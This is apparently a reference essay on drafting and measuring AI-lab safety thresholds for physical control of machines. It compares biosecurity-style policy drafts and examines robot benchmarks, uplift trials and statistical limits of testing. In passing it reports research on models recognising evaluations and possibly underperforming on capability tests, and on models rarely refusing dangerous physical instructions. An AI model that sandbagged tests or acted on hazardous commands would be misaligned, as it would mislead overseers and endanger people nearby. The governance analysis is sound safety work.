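No AI lab has published wording for a physical-control threshold. The five drafts below are illustrations written for this reference. Four copy the designs that biosecurity officials have tried since 1975, and one copies the uplift wording in labs' weapons thresholds. In each draft, "the safeguards" means the stronger protections a developer would have to apply before going ahead. The numbers are placeholders that make the drafts concrete enough to test.

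*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) applies the biosecurity category of dual-use research of concern to language models. It suggests that a technology could count as dual-use if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. Including negligence matters for machines because many of the accidents people worry about involve no bad intent.

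### Five illustrative drafts

The US select agent list names organisms. Its counterpart, the machine list, would name machines and sites:

> The safeguards apply if the developer connects the model, or knowingly lets a customer connect it, to a surgical robot, a driverless vehicle on public roads, a laboratory that holds listed pathogens, a site covered by major-accident rules, or the controls of a power station or public water supply.

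A threshold worded as a list of models would go out of date too quickly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, against 40 robot-control models and two other language models on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks. Astra had the highest success rate, at 22.5 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best robot-control model and 0.9 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. A list of robot foundation models would have left out Astra. Earlier in 2026, the Physical AI Safety Institute had written that developers weren't using language models to control robots directly, because they did it badly.

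The Fink committee listed worrying kinds of result instead of organisms. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, turned a later version of that list into AI abilities. For example, the item on changing which hosts a pathogen infects became an ability to design genes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one. They recommend testing for such abilities rather than for risks tied to named pathogens, because lists adapt poorly to new technology and can make people feel safer than they are. An ability list for machines might read:

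> The safeguards apply if the model, given suitable equipment, can do any of the following without a person choosing its steps: complete a physical task that it was not trained for and that would take a skilled person a full day; direct 100 or more machines at once; repair or replace the equipment it depends on; or keep a machine running after a protective system should have stopped it.

An outcome test would ask what the model's control of a machine is likely to lead to:

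> The safeguards apply if experts on the equipment see a non-trivial likelihood that, within a year, the model's control of it will cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The phrase "non-trivial likelihood" comes from the US pathogen policy of July 2026, and the figures are those OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses for California's SB 53. The time limit is there because almost any heavy machine will cause a disaster if it runs for long enough.

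Graded containment, the design of the NIH Guidelines, matches precautions to the estimated risk of an experiment. A version for machines would set operating levels:

> At Level 1, a person approves each action. At Level 2, the model acts alone, within limits it cannot change on space, force, speed and materials. At Level 3, the model acts outside such limits while a trained person watches and can step in. At Level 4, the model acts outside such limits with nobody watching. The developer permits a level only on equipment for which it has evidence that the model is safe at that level.

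Engineers can already build parts of Level 2. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes software guards that check each action before a robot performs it. A guard can reduce a movement to fit the robot's operating limits, or reject it and end the trial. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, makes a distinction in surgery similar to the one between the lower and higher levels. A system that helps position instruments can leave the main decisions to the surgeon, while one that carries out clinical actions itself needs different validation and a different fallback plan.

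A developer would also need a scale of harm to decide how much evidence each level requires. *From bits to atoms* (2026) grades physical consequences from S1 to S5, but S4 already includes minor injuries and any breach of a robot's predefined safety limits, so S5 would apparently have to cover everything from one serious injury to an explosion that kills hundreds.

The last draft borrows from the weapons thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the wording of six companies and finds slight variations on one question: does the model significantly help people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other resources? An uplift test for machines would read:

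> The safeguards apply if the model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in using machines to cause severe harm than the tools available in 2021 did.

Even in biology, labs haven't agreed on what these words mean. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. Using a fixed year prevents a danger from seeming to shrink as ordinary tools improve, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed definition, so each developer has to use its own judgement.

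### Six test cases

The cases are hypothetical, though most resemble something that exists:

- A surgical robot stitches tissue on its own while a surgeon watches.
- A home humanoid cooks and tidies for a family that has bought it outright.
- A company runs 4,000 driverless taxis on the same software.
- A general-purpose model chooses and runs experiments overnight in an automated biology laboratory. The laboratory holds no listed pathogens but has equipment that could grow them.
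- A university publishes the weights of a robot model that can do short household tasks with two arms.
- A general-purpose model runs a power station with the operator's login. Staff watch from a control room, and a separate system can shut the station down.

An AI lab's policy on severe risks should cover the biology laboratory, and the AI lab should at least examine the power station. The taxi fleet is borderline because of its size. The surgical robot, the humanoid and the university's model seem better suited to medical-device and product rules, at least while each failure harms one patient or household.

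| Case | Machine list | Ability list | Outcome test | Operating levels | Uplift test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Level 3 | Not covered |
| Home humanoid | Not covered | Not yet | Only if many robots fail together | Level 4 | Not covered |
| Driverless taxi fleet | Covered | Depends how copies count | Experts would disagree | Level 4 | Not covered |
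| Biology laboratory | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered | Level 4 | Probably covered |
| University's open model | Not covered | Not yet | Probably not covered | Nobody can enforce a level | Probably not covered |
| Power station | Covered | Covered | Experts would disagree | Level 2 or 3 | Not covered |

### False alarms and misses

The machine list covers the surgical robot, which can kill only one patient at a time, but misses the biology laboratory. This closely resembles the horsepox case, because the laboratory has nothing on the list until the model makes it. A list is still useful for some purposes. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists of pathogens work well for controlling access to whole organisms, and a power station is even easier to define than a virus. A developer can easily ask a customer whether it plans to connect the model to one.

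The ability list applies to a model wherever it runs, so the safeguards would apply to the models in the laboratory and the power station even when somebody asks them for a recipe. The taxi company could argue that its software doesn't direct 4,000 machines, because each car runs a separate copy that drives only that car. A similar gap let Boston University compare its hybrid coronavirus with whichever parent virus suited its argument.

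The choice of abilities also affects which models reach the threshold first. Astra led the RoboDojo ranking overall, but *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that Astra completed only 8 per cent of the long tasks and 4 per cent of the precise ones, compared with about 20 and 17 per cent for the best robot-control model. A draft that stressed long tasks would therefore rank the robot-control model above Astra, reversing their order in the overall ranking. A "full day" of work also means something different for a drone, a pipetting robot and a humanoid. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, says that robot bodies and tasks vary so widely that researchers still lack safety concepts that work across platforms.

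The outcome test comes closest to measuring what matters, but it is the hardest to apply consistently. At the power station, one expert might trust the separate shutdown system while another might see ways around it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) supports this kind of test for research, arguing that governance should respond to risk instead of relying solely on scientific field or terminology. But the July 2026 pathogen policy uses a similar test, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that its vague wording worries even some people who want stricter rules.

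The words "single incident" cause the same problem here as in SB 53. The forum post *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* describes one robot's failure as usually local and bounded. But a faulty update could make 60 home robots each start a fatal fire on the same night, and the outcome test would cover the update only if the fires counted as one incident.

Operating levels apply to every deployed machine, so every deployment needs evidence and somebody to check it. Like the SAE levels for cars, they also do not reflect how much harm a system could do. The humanoid, the taxis and the biology laboratory are all at Level 4, although the worst outcome in a laboratory is far worse than the worst in a kitchen. Operating levels do not work at all for the university's model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them at any level.

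The uplift test measures only what a person gains from a model, so it misses nearly all the risks of physical control. It covers the biology laboratory, where a novice could get experiments done that he couldn't do himself. But the power station's staff already know how to run it, and the danger there is that the model makes a mistake or pursues a goal of its own. Labs therefore can't cover physical control just by adding the word "machines" to their weapons thresholds.

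### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

An analogy can be useful even when the two things differ a lot. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers often compare AI to nuclear technology for purposes that don't depend on similarity, such as learning what won't work for AI. Pathogens and AI-controlled machines differ in at least five ways that affect the wording of a threshold.

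A microbiologist can sequence a sample to check whether it is on a list of regulated pathogens, and a stored sample stays the same from one day to the next. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and its owner can change what it does by giving it new tools or a little more training. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose agents were good enough for a class of robot tasks that depend mostly on planning, without a purpose-built robot model or recorded demonstrations. This is a good reason for a threshold to name the machines or the harm and leave the type of model open.

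Pathogens can also spread by themselves. One infected laboratory worker can start a pandemic, so a biosecurity rule has to treat even a very small accident as potentially unlimited. A runaway forklift can harm only the people within its reach. Shared software can cause many forklifts to fail at once, but the harm is still limited by the number of forklifts. A physical-control threshold can therefore tolerate more small failures than a pathogen rule can. Of the six cases, only the biology laboratory is an exception, because its product might spread.

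Anyone with enough storage can make a perfect copy of a model's weights, whereas growing a virus takes equipment and skill. Removing dangerous material from the training data before release may not help for long. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left viruses infecting humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its open genetics model. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the model on such viruses. A developer that plans to publish weights has to apply the threshold before release and consider what the model could do after others train it further.

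Governments control much pathogen research through the money they give to universities. In a footnote to the July 2026 policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping everyone from doing dangerous work would take further legislation. It strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures. Most of the leading AI labs and robot companies run on private investment, so a similar funding rule would barely affect them. The rule could cover the university's robot model, which is probably the least dangerous of the six cases.

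Machines are easier to control than pathogens in one respect, because people can count them and, if the owner cooperates, switch them off. Taxis have number plates and a factory has to build each robot, while a few bacteria can become billions overnight. A threshold for machines can therefore include a number of machines, which would make little sense for bacteria. Counting works less well when a model takes over existing equipment, such as the controls of an old power station, because an inspector outside would see nothing new.

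### Physical control and OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The six cases meet these criteria to very different degrees, so "physical control" is probably too broad a category to accept or reject as a whole.

The biology laboratory meets the criteria best. A model that made a pandemic pathogen there could kill far more than the thousands of people in the severity criterion, nobody could reverse the pathogen's release, and no AI model of 2021 could run such a laboratory unaided. But OpenAI's biology threshold already covers this case in its clause about connecting a model to equipment. A new threshold would extend coverage only to dangerous products that aren't biological or chemical threats, and the harm from those may not be severe enough.

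At their present scale, the surgical robot, the humanoid and the university's model do not meet the threshold's severity condition, and the taxi fleet almost certainly doesn't either.

A model running a single power station would not meet the severity condition unless the station is nuclear or the model controls a large dam, but the same model could run many stations. The grid of continental Europe keeps fast reserves for a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, so it can easily absorb the loss of one 500-megawatt station. If seven such stations shut down together because their models made the same mistake, the grid would lose 3.5 gigawatts, which is more than those reserves cover. To show severe harm, the lab would also have to explain why the power stayed off, since stations can usually restart and grid operators can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

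It's also doubtful that this risk is net new. In 2021, an attacker could already have tried to disable many stations through a shared software supplier. The new element would be a single decision-maker that many owners had willingly put in charge and that might fail even without an attacker. This seems the best candidate for a severe physical-control risk that other thresholds miss. It doesn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria, but it would fit the company's Research Categories, which are for risks that need more study.

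### A combined draft

A combined draft has to avoid both the gaps of the 2012 pathogen policy and the overreach of the 2025 order. It can use broad criteria to decide which models deserve a closer look and a narrower one to decide which need restrictions. Like the others, this is an illustration written for this reference:

> A model reaches the alert level if, given suitable equipment, it can complete a day-long physical task it was not trained for without a person choosing its steps, or if copies of it control more than 100 machines or ten essential sites. The developer then asks experts on each kind of equipment whether they see a non-trivial likelihood that the model's control of it will cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage within a year. The experts count the same failure in several machines as one incident and rely only on protections the model cannot override. If they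 see such a likelihood, the model has reached the threshold for that equipment. Above the threshold, the developer permits only operating Levels 1 and 2 on that equipment until a safety case supports a higher level. The developer also does not publish the model's weights until a safety case covers the uses other people could foreseeably make of them. The threshold does not restrict uses in which the model controls no equipment.

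The restrictions apply to one kind of equipment at a time, much as California stopped Waymo from driving on freeways but let it continue on city streets. They would not affect people using the same model in a chat window.

The surgical robot might reach the alert level if hospitals bought more than 100, but the experts could point out that a surgeon watches each one. A successful home humanoid would reach it soon after going on sale, and the experts would concentrate on faults that could affect every robot at once. The taxi company could use the evidence from its driving permits. The biology laboratory would probably reach the threshold itself, which would mean restricting the materials available to the model or having a person approve its experiments. A single power station would get a review and probably no restrictions, but the review would be much more serious if the same model ran ten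 stations.

The university's model would stay below the alert level for now. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, starts with cheap tests of general capability and leaves tests for specific hazards until later. The university could do the same. But if 5,000 people downloaded its model and put it on their own robots, the university might never find out that the model was running on more than 100 machines.

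The combined draft has other weaknesses. Experts will still disagree about what counts as "non-trivial". A bar of 50 deaths is far below the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies, so the draft would fit better among Google DeepMind's tracked levels. The draft also works only if someone can measure whether a model can do a day's unfamiliar physical work.

### The case for no separate threshold

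Astra is the best evidence against adding a threshold for physical control. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Outside evaluations that put Astra ahead of the robot-control models came out in September, by which time the hacking threshold had already led OpenAI to consider stronger safeguards for the model. If the same general improvements make models better at both hacking and robot control, a lab will seldom have a model that reaches only the physical-control threshold.

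People outside the AI lab can address most of the remaining dangers more directly. A power company can refuse to give a model a login to its systems, and a regulator can inspect a taxi. For biology laboratories, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls for checks on customers, screening of DNA sequences, and oversight of the companies and benchtop machines that make DNA. These measures can work regardless of which model placed the order. AI labs could also make smaller changes to their policies, such as reassessing a model before connecting it to a new kind of equipment.

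Supporters of a separate threshold can reply that safeguards against hacking don't make a model refuse dangerous physical instructions. Leet and colleagues gave six language models control of a two-armed robot and four dangerous instructions, with 20 trials of each. Astra and three of the others usually refused to stab a baby doll. But when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium battery in a pot of water, no model refused more than 5 per cent of the time. These results are worrying for anyone who plans to sell a kitchen robot, but they are much weaker evidence for a threshold on catastrophic risk, because even a serious kitchen fire is several orders of magnitude smaller than the harms in OpenAI's framework.

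On present evidence, the case against a separate threshold is stronger than the case for one at labs that already have thresholds for weapons and hacking. The case against is weaker for a robotics company that has neither, because its specialised model could control thousands of machines without learning to hack. It would also weaken considerably if many power, water or chemical companies gave control of their systems to the same general-purpose model, because the model would then have access that a hacker would need to break in to get.

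## Can a lab measure whether a model has crossed the threshold?

A lab can show that a model has a physical ability by giving it a robot and watching it succeed. Showing that a model lacks the ability is much harder, because a failure may come from the robot, from the software that connects the model to it, or from too few attempts. Safety policies mostly require evidence that the ability is absent, since a lab must rule out a dangerous ability before releasing a model without extra safeguards.

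Evaluators can run a model on simulated or real robots, measure how much it helps people who work with robots, or ask it to judge whether a situation is dangerous. In late 2026, the best scores on different robot tests ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a lab's conclusion would depend heavily on which test it chose.

### Simulated robots

Simulation is the cheapest test because failed attempts do no physical damage. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a 2026 paper from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues connected general-purpose models to robot arms through AMP1, a software harness that passes camera images to the model, runs the code it writes and turns its commands into movement. They tested the models on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 object-handling tasks, giving each model a written instruction and one attempt per episode, with no demonstrations or practice. Over 1,200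 episodes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 82.8 per cent. The strongest robot-control model on the public leaderboard managed 51 per cent.

The same generation of models does far worse on other simulations. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 84 tasks, including driving, flying and keeping a legged robot upright. GPT-6 Astra completed 16 and Opus 5.5 completed 13. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, completed none of 25 test tasks in a simulated environment called RoboWorld.

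Some of this spread reflects harder tasks, but some comes from the scoring. Bagherieh and colleagues examined Argon's 173 failures on RoboLab-120 and traced 121 of them to the benchmark. Some objects were too heavy or the wrong shape for the gripper, and in other cases the checking program rejected a correct result.

When there is no program to check whether a robot succeeded, evaluators often ask another model to judge from a recording. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, report that the best of 13 such judges on one benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, and guessing would score 0.5. Suppose a judge is right 77 per cent of the time on both. If a robot succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, the judge would pass about 26, made up of about 4 real successes and 22 failures. If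 the robot succeeded in 95, the judge would pass only about 74. A lab using this judge could therefore raise a false alarm about a weak model and underrate a very good one.

Researchers can also pause a simulator while the model thinks. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this with legged robots in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, to find out what a faster model could do. Balancing in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one. A lab would have to decide whether its threshold applies to a model at today's speed or to the same model on faster computers.

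### Real robots

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, measures how well a language model can control a robot on tasks that don't require dexterity. The model drove a small wheeled robot around a building by choosing simple actions, such as moving forward, taking a photo or sending a message. The overall job was to deliver butter, and the six tasks included working out which bag held the butter and noticing that the person who wanted it had moved. Each model attempted each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, while three people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95 per cent.

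Some of the failures were physical accidents. Models that hadn't been told they were controlling a wheeled robot drove it down the stairs. Telling them helped, but one model then approached the stairs to take a photo as a warning and steered so badly that it drove off the edge.

A year later, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine newer models direct control of a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and standing bottles upright. A model could make up to 40 moves in a trial, and software limited how far an arm could travel in one move. Each model ran 20 trials of every task and earned partial credit for finishing part of it. Argon had the best mean score, 48.4 per cent, 0.13 of a point ahead of Opus 5.5. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of their trials, but across all nine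 models, only 6 of the 180 trials of the bottle task ended with any bottle upright.

Leet and colleagues estimate that the record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take the best score to 97 per cent. But it suggests that a robot test can be out of date within two months.

Bagherieh and colleagues also ran trials on real hardware. Opus 5.5, working through AMP1, succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts (96 per cent) at 12 tasks, such as nesting cups and putting away every tool except the hammer. Leet and colleagues had scored the same model at about 48 per cent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the robots, tasks and scoring differed and AMP1 let the model write code. But a lab with a threshold of 75 per cent success would have found Opus 5.5 well below it on one robot and well above it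 on the other.

| Test | Robots | Best result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, run by Bagherieh and colleagues | Simulated | Gemini 4 Argon, 85.6% | Most remaining failures come from the benchmark |
| RobotWorld, by Yang and colleagues | Simulated | GPT-6 Astra, 19.0% (16 of 84) | One counted outcome per task |
| RoboWorld, in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* | Simulated | 0 of 25 for all three models | Too hard to tell the models apart |
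| Twelve tasks, by Bagherieh and colleagues | Real | Claude Opus 5.5, 96.3% | The makers of the harness chose the tasks |
| Six tasks, by Leet and colleagues | Real | Gemini 4 Argon, 48.4% | Partial credit; limit of 40 moves |

All the tasks in the real trials were short. AMP1's successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of those seconds thinking. An eight-hour day would hold about 100 such tasks. If each succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time and the model could never recover from a mistake, it would complete the whole day's tasks about 2 per cent of the time. Testing for a threshold worded around a day of unfamiliar physical work would therefore require much longer trials or heavy reliance on extrapolation.

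### What a few trials can show

Real trials are slow, so samples are small. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the natural estimate of its success rate is 50 per cent. But a robot with a true rate of 27 per cent would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding 10 or more times, and one with a true rate of 73 per cent would have the same chance of succeeding 10 or fewer times. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 27 to 73 per cent.

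Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts on Butter-Bench, or 40 per cent. If the six tasks were equally hard, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 23 to 59 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1, which came second with 11 successes, may have been just as good.

Even a long run with no failures, the result evaluators would most like to see, only limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest plausible failure rate after a clean run, about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, so a robot that does 1,000 jobs a day could still fail nearly ten times a day.

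The same calculation applies to a model that never succeeds. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave Astra three real attempts at each of 16 household tasks, and Astra failed all three at unscrewing a bottle cap. After three failures, a true success rate of up to 63 per cent is still plausible. Astra also failed all 12 attempts at the four hardest tasks, which is better evidence but only lowers the upper limit to about 22 per cent.

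Even at 99 per cent reliability per step, a model that can't undo its mistakes completes a 50-step task only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). To complete the task 90 per cent of the time, it would need about 99.8 per cent reliability per step. An evaluator would have to see about 1,500 steps without an error to confirm that.

### Counting miles

Much more testing is needed when the harm is rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving *n* miles without a death supports the claim that the death rate is at most about 3/*n* per mile, so *n* has to be 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at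 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is almost the distance in RAND's calculation, which requires that there be no deaths. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025. The Waymo car was empty and doesn't seem to have been at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that the other driver caused.

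Injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers had one such crash per million miles, they would have had 270 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 49. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on which human drivers Waymo used for comparison. A good average can also hide poor performance in a dangerous setting, such as the construction zones that led California to bar the cars from freeways.

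No developer of a general-purpose model seems to have a comparable record for factories or laboratories. To show from its operating record alone that serious accidents happen at most once in 100,000 hours, one plant would have to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without one. A hundred identical plants could do it in about four months, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

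### The robot and the software around the model

Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the model. Several models could write a program that kept a four-legged robot balanced, but none got a humanoid up off the ground. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports a similar spread for object handling alone. Opus 5.5 completed 87 of 182 tasks from 13 simulation benchmarks, including every task from two benchmarks and none from another two. A lab that had tested a model only on a robot arm would know little about what the model could do with a crane.

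Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out an ability a model has. Opus 5.5 completed 25.3 per cent of a set of 30 RoboLab tasks through a harness called Astranomy, but 82.8 per cent of the full 120 tasks through AMP1. Small aids can also matter. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, a pointer it could move around the camera image to identify objects and read distances. Its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

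Older models may also have had abilities that their developers missed. In the tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, no model, including Claude Opus 4.5, completed more than 5.5 per cent of a set of kitchen tasks when it moved the arm directly. In November, Bagherieh and colleagues connected Opus 4.5 to AMP1, and it completed 35.2 per cent of RoboLab-120. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the better software probably accounts for part of the gain. A lab can't expect to anticipate in its own tests every harness that somebody will build in the following year.

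Practice and hints can both raise a model's success rate. Bagherieh and colleagues let an agent practise the RoboDojo tasks and keep notes, without changing the model's weights. Its success on new layouts rose from 26.4 to 84.1 per cent. In *LEAF* (2026), Astra and a Claude Opus model had to take a card off a shelf by sliding out the end that had no weight on it. After failing with the weighted end, they chose it again in 10 of 11 cases. They succeeded in all nine attempts after someone told them why they had failed, a hint that a customer or an attacker could also give.

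Simulation can be a fairly good guide to real performance when researchers match the two carefully. Yu and colleagues weighed objects, adjusted friction and matched camera positions to build simulated copies of their 16 tasks. Astra succeeded in 41.7 per cent of the simulated attempts and 45.8 per cent of the real ones. But with only 48 attempts in each setting, the study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), however, reports that Astra did well on several simulation benchmarks but succeeded in only 40 per cent of 25 real attempts, partly because it misjudged how to rotate objects.

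Skills can also transfer from simulation to a new robot. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model trained without any data from real robots. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a type of real robot it had not trained on, while the model before this training succeeded in none. A developer therefore can't rule out physical ability just because it left data from real robots out of the training data.

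### Robot dogs and drones

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), that team completed more tasks and took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, but the team with Claude was the only one to make substantial progress towards it.

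The design is sound, but the trial is far too small to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Teammates worked together, so the experiment compares two teams rather than eight individuals. One gifted programmer, or one bad decision about how to connect to the robot, could explain much of the difference between them. The task of fetching a ball was also harmless, which made the trial possible but leaves open how much Claude would help with a dangerous one.

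Before *Project Fetch*, Anthropic had checked that its best model at the time, Opus 4.1, couldn't do the tasks alone. Ten months later, in a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot to the newer Opus 4.7 with no human teammates. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it.

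Within ten months, Claude could do these tasks with hardly any human help, so measuring how much it helped a person had become mostly uninformative. This is a problem for a threshold based on uplift, because a lab that ran only uplift trials could miss the change.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* used a more worrying task, finding and following a person indoors with a drone. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts, such as building a map and detecting the person, and tested 15 models on them in simulation. To pass a part, a model had to match software that Andon Labs' staff wrote with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5 passed four parts in at least one of ten runs, but only three on average. On a real drone, it followed a person well but flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

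Across the models, occasional passes came about six months before consistent ones. A lab that based its threshold on the best run would therefore get about six months more warning than one that used the average. The best run seems the better measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can try again, while the average and worst runs matter more for accidents.

### Judging physical danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognises a dangerous situation. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They based it partly on hospital injury reports and on images of places where robots work, and used AI to edit some images to make the scenes hazardous. Models answered questions about what a robot should do, and the researchers compared the answers with human judgements. The highest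 agreement was 84.3 per cent, achieved with the help of written safety rules that a model had generated. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, which adds videos of safe situations turning unsafe and tests whether models respect the limits of a particular robot, such as how much it can safely lift.

A good score shows that a model knows an action is dangerous, but not that it will refuse to do it. In the *Inspect Robots* trials, some models almost never refused to put a screwdriver in a toaster, though they could presumably have explained the danger. A good score also can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, because knowing what injures people is as useful to someone who wants to hurt them as it is for operating a robot safely.

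Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, for example by answering a safety quiz more cautiously than they would act, or by performing below their ability on a capability test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Models can probably recognise a test more easily in a simulated kitchen than in a real one, which is a reason to keep some real trials even if simulation predicts success rates well.

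### Too unreliable for work, but still dangerous

A robot that succeeds one time in 20 is too unreliable for kitchen work, but it may be useful to an attacker who needs only one success. At that rate, 50 independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). Real attempts are seldom independent, as the repeated mistakes with the card in *LEAF* show, and an attacker may get only one attempt before somebody notices. Low reliability is therefore a better safeguard against a public attack than against an experiment that someone can repeat in private.

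Failures can also cause harm. Leet and colleagues report that *An Unexpected Robot Policy* stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. In Leet and colleagues' own tests, Argon sometimes left an arm in a strained position for so long while thinking that the arm overheated. Berman and colleagues had to stop a robot dog when Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door. A capability test would count each of these incidents as a failure, and so as evidence that the model was further from the threshold.

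Accidents may be most frequent when a model is good enough for people to connect it to machines but still makes many mistakes. A threshold that required high reliability would take effect only after that stage. A lab worried about accidents would need to record the damage done in failed trials as well as the success rate.

### When Anthropic couldn't rule a threshold out

Anthropic has already had trouble judging thresholds in fields with more mature tests than robotics. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not clearly rule out the level of biological-weapons risk that called for these safeguards, though it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, people with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on plans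 for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. The model evidently helped, but the trial couldn't establish how much help would make ASL-3 necessary.

The precaution caused fairly little disruption because the new restrictions on answers affected a narrow set of topics. Applying the same approach to a model that already runs equipment in hundreds of laboratories could stop useful work on weak evidence.

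By early 2026, several of Anthropic's quicker tests were no longer informative. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for autonomous research, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. When Anthropic introduced the third version of its safety policy that February, it acknowledged a similar problem in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

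In November 2026, Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met based on a forecast, as its policy allows. Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had based the finding on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The outside evaluator METR published its own assessment of the company's progress on 5 November.

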